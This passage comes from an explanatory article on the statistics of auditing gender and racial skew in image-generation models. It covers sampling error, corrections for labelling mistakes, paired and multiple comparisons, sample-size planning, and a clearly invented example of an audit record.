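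A standard error of 0.03 is realistic for SDXL's lowest results if each comes from 150 independent images. The paper reports 1,000 images per description, but the published gender scores fit a sample of about 150 better. Three of the scores for the model Blip3-o are 0.0578, which is the entropy when one image in 150 is labelled a different gender from the rest. No split of 1,000 labelled images gives that value.

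An error of this size can't explain the difference between SDXL (0.29) and Flux1-dev (0.67), the model with the highest worst-case score. It could affect closer comparisons, such as the one between Harmon (0.47) and Bagel (0.50).

Chen and colleagues calculate bootstrap intervals by resampling the nine descriptions. The intervals are 0.26 to 0.36 for SDXL and 0.66 to 0.68 for Flux1-dev, so the difference between these models doesn't depend on one or two descriptions. But a resample can't contain a result lower than the lowest one observed. In 26% of resamples, the lowest result appears at least twice, and the 10th percentile then equals it. The lower limits for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large are therefore their lowest results, 0.2591 and 0.3553. These intervals can't show how badly the models would do on a tenth description, and they don't correct the exaggeration from choosing the minimum.

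Chen and colleagues also compare the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles to show that their conclusions are stable. For four of the eight models, the published 5th percentile is higher than the 10th, which is impossible if both are calculated from the same nine results. This check needs correcting before it can support the ranking. An auditor could remove the exaggeration by using half the images to find each model's worst descriptions and the other half to score them.

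### Errors in the labels

Even when an auditor keeps every image, mistakes in the labels can shift the measured share. If a is the classifier's accuracy on women and b its accuracy on men, and the true share of women is p, the expected measured share is:

measured share = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The first term counts women whom the classifier labels correctly, and the second counts men whom it labels as women. More images reduce the random error around this value but don't bring the value closer to p.

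Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this on faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. People labeled about 9,000 of the faces, and 64.2% were women. The best classifier correctly classified 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, so the formula predicts a measured share of 0.642 × 0.947 + 0.358 × 0.017, or 61.4% women. The measured average over 30 batches of 400 images was 61.0%, with a 95% interval of 60.2% to 61.8%, which is narrow but excludes the true share. A weaker classifier, with accuracies of 80.1% and 91.9%, gave 53.2%, which would make a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

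When a classifier is equally accurate for women and men, its errors pull the measured share towards 50% and make skew look smaller. When the two accuracies differ, the errors can also create skew where none exists. The weaker classifier would label about 44% of images from a perfectly balanced generator as women.

Solving the formula for p gives the correction that Teo and colleagues propose:

p = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

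For the better classifier, this is (0.610 − 0.017)/0.930, or 63.8%, which is within half a point of the share that people found.

They also point out that earlier debiasing methods had reported relative improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, smaller than the smallest error of 4.98% in their tests of gender on StyleGAN2. This error matters less if the same classifier labels the images before and after debiasing with the same accuracies, because most of it cancels. The better classifier would then shrink a true difference by 7% but would not create a false one. The problem is more serious if debiasing changes the images enough to change the accuracies.

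Dividing by a + b − 1 in the correction magnifies sampling noise by 8% for the better classifier and 39% for the weaker one. It can also produce a negative share when a group is very rare. The correction requires accurate values of a and b for the images under audit. Girrbach and colleagues' labeller was right for 228 of 229 people in a human-labelled test set, but that set included only images of single people, and the audit also contained groups and small background figures.

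One way to measure the accuracies is to generate images with known labels. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* does this with prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and records abstentions separately from mistakes. These accuracies may overstate those in an ordinary audit, because a model might draw a group's features more distinctly when the prompt names the group.

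With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested FairFace, a widely used classifier, on portraits of known groups and found that it often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. An uncorrected audit would therefore tend to overcount Indian people and undercount the other two groups, even if the generator produced every group equally often.

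When the error rates are unknown, an auditor can calculate how large they would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of faces as White and never mislabels a White face. For the true share to be 50%, it would have to label 60% of non-White faces as White. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that label error is an implausible explanation for the strong White majority in its images.

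The same study shows why a single overall accuracy figure isn't enough to judge smaller differences. Its attractiveness classifier was wrong for 23% of female faces but only 9% of male ones. However, classifier error could explain the 13.9-point increase in attractiveness labels between neutral and angry faces only if the false positive rate also changed with the emotion.

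## Comparing models and reporting their scores

A comparison between two models carries the random error of both. If the models' true shares for a group are p_A and p_B, and the auditor draws n_A and n_B independent images, the standard error of the difference is:

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

With 100 images from each model and shares near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points. If 60 of one model's images show women and 48 of the other's do, the interval for the 12-point difference runs from about −2 to 26, and the models may well have the same true share. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test. Each interval has a margin of about 10 points, so they overlap until the shares are almost 20 points apart, although a 14-point difference is already significant.

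To plan a comparison, the auditor chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and solves for the number of images per model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. When rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 390 images per model, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570. With only 100 images per model, an auditor would miss a true 10-point difference about 70% of the time.

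A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike. We can conclude that they differ by less than 5 points only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. Even if the measured difference is zero, this requires about 770 images per model.

This test compares group shares, which can differ between models even when their skew is the same. If women make up 40% of one model's outputs and 60% of another's, the shares differ by 20 points, but both are 10 points from an even split. The difference in shares equals the difference in skew only when both models over-represent the same group.

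### Using the same prompts for both models

When an audit covers many prompts, the auditor can make the comparison much more precise by giving both models the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language-model tests, and they work equally well with prompts in place of questions and group shares in place of scores. If SE_A and SE_B are the models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their shares across prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

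√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

Two image models usually overlap to some extent in which jobs they depict as male, so r is positive. In the earlier example of 50 prompts with 20 images each, where half the prompts produce images of men 85% of the time and the other half 15%, each model's standard error is 5.1 points. The margin of error on the difference between the models is 14 points if each model gets different prompts, but 4.5 points if both get the same prompts and r = 0.9.

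If the standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction r. (Miller's own example has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half. The 969 questions he then calculates for detecting a 3-point difference should be about 730.)

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of images per prompt from each model, σ² is the average of p(1 − p) within prompts, and ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the models. Suppose that difference has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each prompt has a split of about 85/15. Detecting an average difference of 5 points then takes:

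| Images per prompt | Prompts | Images per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 870 |
| 5 | 230 | 1,150 |
| 20 | 110 | 2,200 |

Generating one image per prompt requires the fewest images to estimate an average share, but it's useless for a score based on each prompt's own parity gap.

Miller warns against lowering a language model's temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, greedy decoding removes the random variation within each question but triples the variation between questions. In a skew audit, greedy decoding would also change the demographic shares that the auditor wants to measure.

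An auditor comparing two models can also get an interval by resampling whole prompts, as long as both models' images are kept for each prompt drawn. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) resamples source images, keeping all the repeated edits of each, for commercial systems that each edited the same images three times. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by assuming the questions were independent.

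Comparing a model with itself is an easy way to check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which two samples from one model should show no difference. *IMPLICIT-Bench* unintentionally comes close to one by running Stable Diffusion 3 twice on its neutral prompts with different seeds. The average stereotype ratings were 3.15 and 3.22. Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, so whether it ranks above or below Stable Diffusion 3 depends on which run the reader uses.

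### Many comparisons at once

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts with three image models. The prompts name an occupation, a place or a surname. Comparing every pair of models on every prompt would take 450 tests for each racial group. Even if the models were identical, about 22 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level.

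The Bonferroni correction would raise the margin on each comparison from 14 points to 27. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/450, the next with 0.05/449 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false findings among the differences it flags, which suits a search for prompts to examine further.

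The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the auditor made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, tests every pair of models and corrects for all of those tests, including any the user might not have reported.

### Supported, violated or inconclusive

A regulator or buyer may accept a small amount of skew, in which case testing for any difference from parity asks too much. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from September 2026, sets a tolerance in advance and allows three verdicts. It takes the largest parity gap across several guidance scales and puts an interval around it:

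largest measured gap ± √( ln(2K/α) / (2N) )

K is the number of scales, N the number of images per scale, and α the accepted error rate. If the whole interval is at or below the tolerance, the audit supports the claim that the model is fair enough. If the whole interval is above the tolerance, the model violates it; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value, whatever their distribution. The K inside the logarithm splits the error rate among the scales, so the interval covers the worst one. The interval remains valid when the auditor uses the same seeds at every scale, as in this audit.

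For five settings, 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, the Hoeffding formula requires about 1,060 images per setting, or 5,300 for one prompt. A normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction would require about 660 per setting for shares near 50% and about 240 for shares near 90%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more images because it allows for the largest possible variance.

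The audit tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without the adjusted empty prompt from *Stay Fair!*. It measured the average masculinity score from CLIP instead of a group share. It used a tolerance of 10 points, 90% confidence and 1,000 samples per scale.

| Prompt | Standard model | With the adjusted empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 37 to 47 points, violated | 16 to 26 points, violated |
| Librarian | 41 to 51 points, violated | 34 to 44 points, violated |
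| Scientist | 7 to 17 points, inconclusive | 4 to 14 points, inconclusive |

The adjustment cut the gap for lawyers by about 20 points but did not change the verdict, so readers need the interval as well as the gap. For scientists, the adjusted model's measured gap was about 9 points. If the gap stayed that size, a "supported" verdict would require roughly 35,000 samples per scale.

The intervals also leave out error from the small model that produced the samples. This model was trained to predict how the masculinity score develops, which is 19 times as fast as generating and scoring images. Its score distributions differed from the real ones by up to 9 points for the scientist prompt, almost as much as the tolerance.

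Sequential auditing requires fewer images because the auditor checks the evidence after each one and stops when it is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't work for this, because repeating the test after each image adds another chance of a false positive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a stopping rule for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people. After each decision, the rule compares how well the data fit a gap between groups that is above the tolerance and one that is below it. The audit stops when one fits much better than the other.

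With a tolerance of 5 points, a classifier with a 17-point gap took an average of 191 queries, and all 20 runs reached the right verdict. Another classifier, with a 9-point gap, took 2,349 queries, and a quarter of its runs were still inconclusive when they stopped. A fixed sample of 4,000 gave the right verdict for both classifiers every time. The reduction in queries is therefore greatest for models whose gap is clearly above the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their thresholds. An image audit would also need a version of the test that compares one share with a reference, rather than comparing two groups' approval rates.

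### Scores from different sample sizes

Published audits rarely use the same sample size. Mucher and colleagues list ten audits, including their own, with between 6 and 10,000 images per prompt. A perfectly balanced model would have an average measured parity gap of 15.6 points in the smallest audit and 0.4 points in the largest.

If the larger study has published its labels, an auditor can recompute its score at the smaller size:

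1. For each prompt, draw a random subset of the larger study's images, without replacement, equal in number to the smaller study's.
2. Compute the score from the subsets exactly as the smaller study did.
3. Repeat several thousand times and average the results.

Suppose study A reports a majority share of 64% for model A from 10 images per prompt, and study B reports 60% for model B from 200. If model B has a 60/40 split on every prompt, its score with 10 images per prompt would average 64.7%, so model A's higher score is no reason to think that model A is more skewed.

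The subsets also need to match the smaller study's prompt wording and selection method. If the larger study spread its 200 images over five wordings of each prompt and the smaller one used a single wording, the subset should come from that wording. If the larger study kept the best of every 16 images and the smaller one kept the best of every 4, the auditor has to go back to the larger study's unranked images and select the best of every 4, because a random subset of the images it kept would still be best-of-16.

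Matching the sample sizes discards data. An auditor who has the raw counts for each prompt from both studies can instead use the corrected squared gap described earlier. Neither method works if a paper reports only its final score.

### Pooled and per-prompt scores

Even with identical sample sizes, a pooled score from one paper can't be compared with a per-prompt score from another. Suppose two models each draw 100 engineers and 100 nurses:

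| Model | Men among engineers | Men among nurses | Pooled parity gap | Average per-prompt gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 points | 40 points |
| B | 60 | 60 | 10 points | 10 points |

Model A is less skewed than model B by the pooled score but four times as skewed by the per-prompt score. If one paper reported A's pooled gap and another reported B's per-prompt gap, a reader would compare 0 with 10 and conclude that A was fair.

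With equal numbers of images per prompt and the same reference, the pooled gap can exceed the true average per-prompt gap only through sampling noise. The two are equal only if no prompts skew in opposite directions. A pooled score therefore gives a rough minimum for the per-prompt score but no useful maximum. Converting one into the other requires the counts for each prompt.

### Reporting conventions proposed so far

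In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues proposed a table for reporting language models' scores. Each row is a set of prompts with particular decoding settings, and each column is a metric computed with a particular tool. Another column gives human ratings of a subsample. In their GPT-3 example, one toxicity classifier scored text about one gender 1.83 times as toxic as text about the other, while a second classifier put the ratio at 0.85. A paper using only one classifier would have reported a clear bias, and its direction would have depended on which classifier was used.

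Each added setting multiplies the number of rows in Akyürek and colleagues' table, so they leave researchers to choose a representative subset. The table has no column for the number of outputs or the error margin, although their results for the most toxic completions show how much the choice of outputs matters.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends generating images with at least three seeds, using judges from two model families and reporting how often they agree, and reporting refusals for each type of bias without filling in the missing images. It also recommends removing images that don't match their prompt and reporting how many remain, because removing them changes which images the average covers. Its own published averages include the mismatched images, so they aren't comparable with scores calculated after removing them.

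For diffusion language models, Che and colleagues ask researchers to report the commit rule and the other sampler settings described in the section on decoding, and to separate the model's own probabilities from what the sampler adds. Their paper also reports labelling accuracy well. The language model that labelled characters' gender was right for 98.5% of 300 human-labelled stories, but for only 72% of the stories where it disagreed with a simple pronoun count.

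A report should name its reference distribution and explain why it was chosen. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* criticises automated audits for adopting equal shares as the target without justifying that choice well. Mucher and colleagues give each prompt its own reference from US census data and let the institution using the audit decide what counts as fair.

### An example record

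None of these proposals covers everything that can change a score. The record below covers all of these factors for an invented audit of an invented image model, "Example 2.1". It includes a full random sample and the images that a product using best-of-4 selection would show.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example 2.1, open weights, downloaded 3 November 2026, file checksum published |
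| Prompts | "A photo of a [job]" for accountant, lawyer, nurse and teacher; no system prompt or rewriting |
| Outputs drawn and kept | 400 drawn per prompt (1,600 in total); all kept for the full sample, 100 per prompt kept after ranking |
| Ranking rule and k | PickScore v1, highest of each group of four (N = 4, k = 1) |
| Seeds | 1 to 400 for every prompt; groups are seeds 1–4, 5–8 and so on |
| Sampler settings | Guidance scale 4.5, 30 steps, 1024 × 1024 pixels |
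| Exclusions | No refusals; gender unclear in 40 of 1,600 images, and in 8 of the 400 top-ranked ones |
| Labeller accuracy | 96% for women and 97% for men, on 400 hand-labelled images from this audit |
| Reference | Equal shares of women and men, because the prompts give no reason to favour either |
| Metric | Parity gap for each prompt, averaged over the four prompts |
| Score | 20.0 points for all images; 22.4 for top-ranked images |
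| Chance level | 2.0 points for all images; 4.0 for top-ranked images |
| 95% interval, these four prompts only | 17.8 to 22.2 for all images; 18.2 to 26.7 for top-ranked images |

The raw counts take four more lines:

| Prompt | All images, women / men | Top-ranked images, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 155 / 233 | 33 / 65 |
| Lawyer | 117 / 273 | 24 / 73 |
| Nurse | 353 / 39 | 90 / 9 |
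| Teacher | 234 / 156 | 56 / 42 |

A reader can use these counts to calculate scores the auditor didn't choose. The pooled gap is 5.1 points for all images and 1.8 for the top-ranked ones, so ranking appears to reduce skew by that measure. It appears to increase the per-prompt score by 2.4 points, but that increase is within random error. A reader can also compare the counts with workforce statistics instead of equal shares. Correcting for labelling errors changes the full-sample score from 20.0 to 21.5 points.

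### Cost, closed products and the single number

The main objection to larger samples is the time and money they take. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen-Image took about 48 seconds to generate an image on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 390 images take about five hours, and 390 for each of 50 prompts take 260 hours per model. Time and money also affect which models auditors test. Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of each model family, so their results may not hold for the more expensive ones.

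Training and checking the fast substitute in the guidance-scale audit took 7,600 full generations per prompt, compared with the 8,000 needed to generate 1,000 images at each of the eight scales. The substitute is worth training only if the auditor goes on to test many more scales or draw many more samples. Using the same prompts for both models is a better shortcut because it adds precision with no extra work. Publishing the record also takes little work, because the auditor already has the counts and settings.

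An auditor can't complete every line for a closed product. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* could identify its two commercial systems only as the latest public versions on 28 January 2026, and it treated both as black boxes. For closed systems in IMPLICIT-Bench, a "seed" only distinguishes one request from another and doesn't fix the starting noise. A company may also rewrite prompts or rank images without disclosing it.

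The auditor can give the access date and interface, write "not disclosed" for any missing details, and alternate requests between the products so that an update during the audit is easier to spot. The comparison is valid for the products as they were on those dates, but it's poor evidence about the underlying models.

Buyers and journalists usually want one number so they can compare two products quickly. A single score is reasonable if the auditor picks the metric before seeing the results and publishes the record with the score. Choosing the metric afterwards is much riskier because, with models like A and B above, the auditor could make either one the winner by deciding whether to pool.
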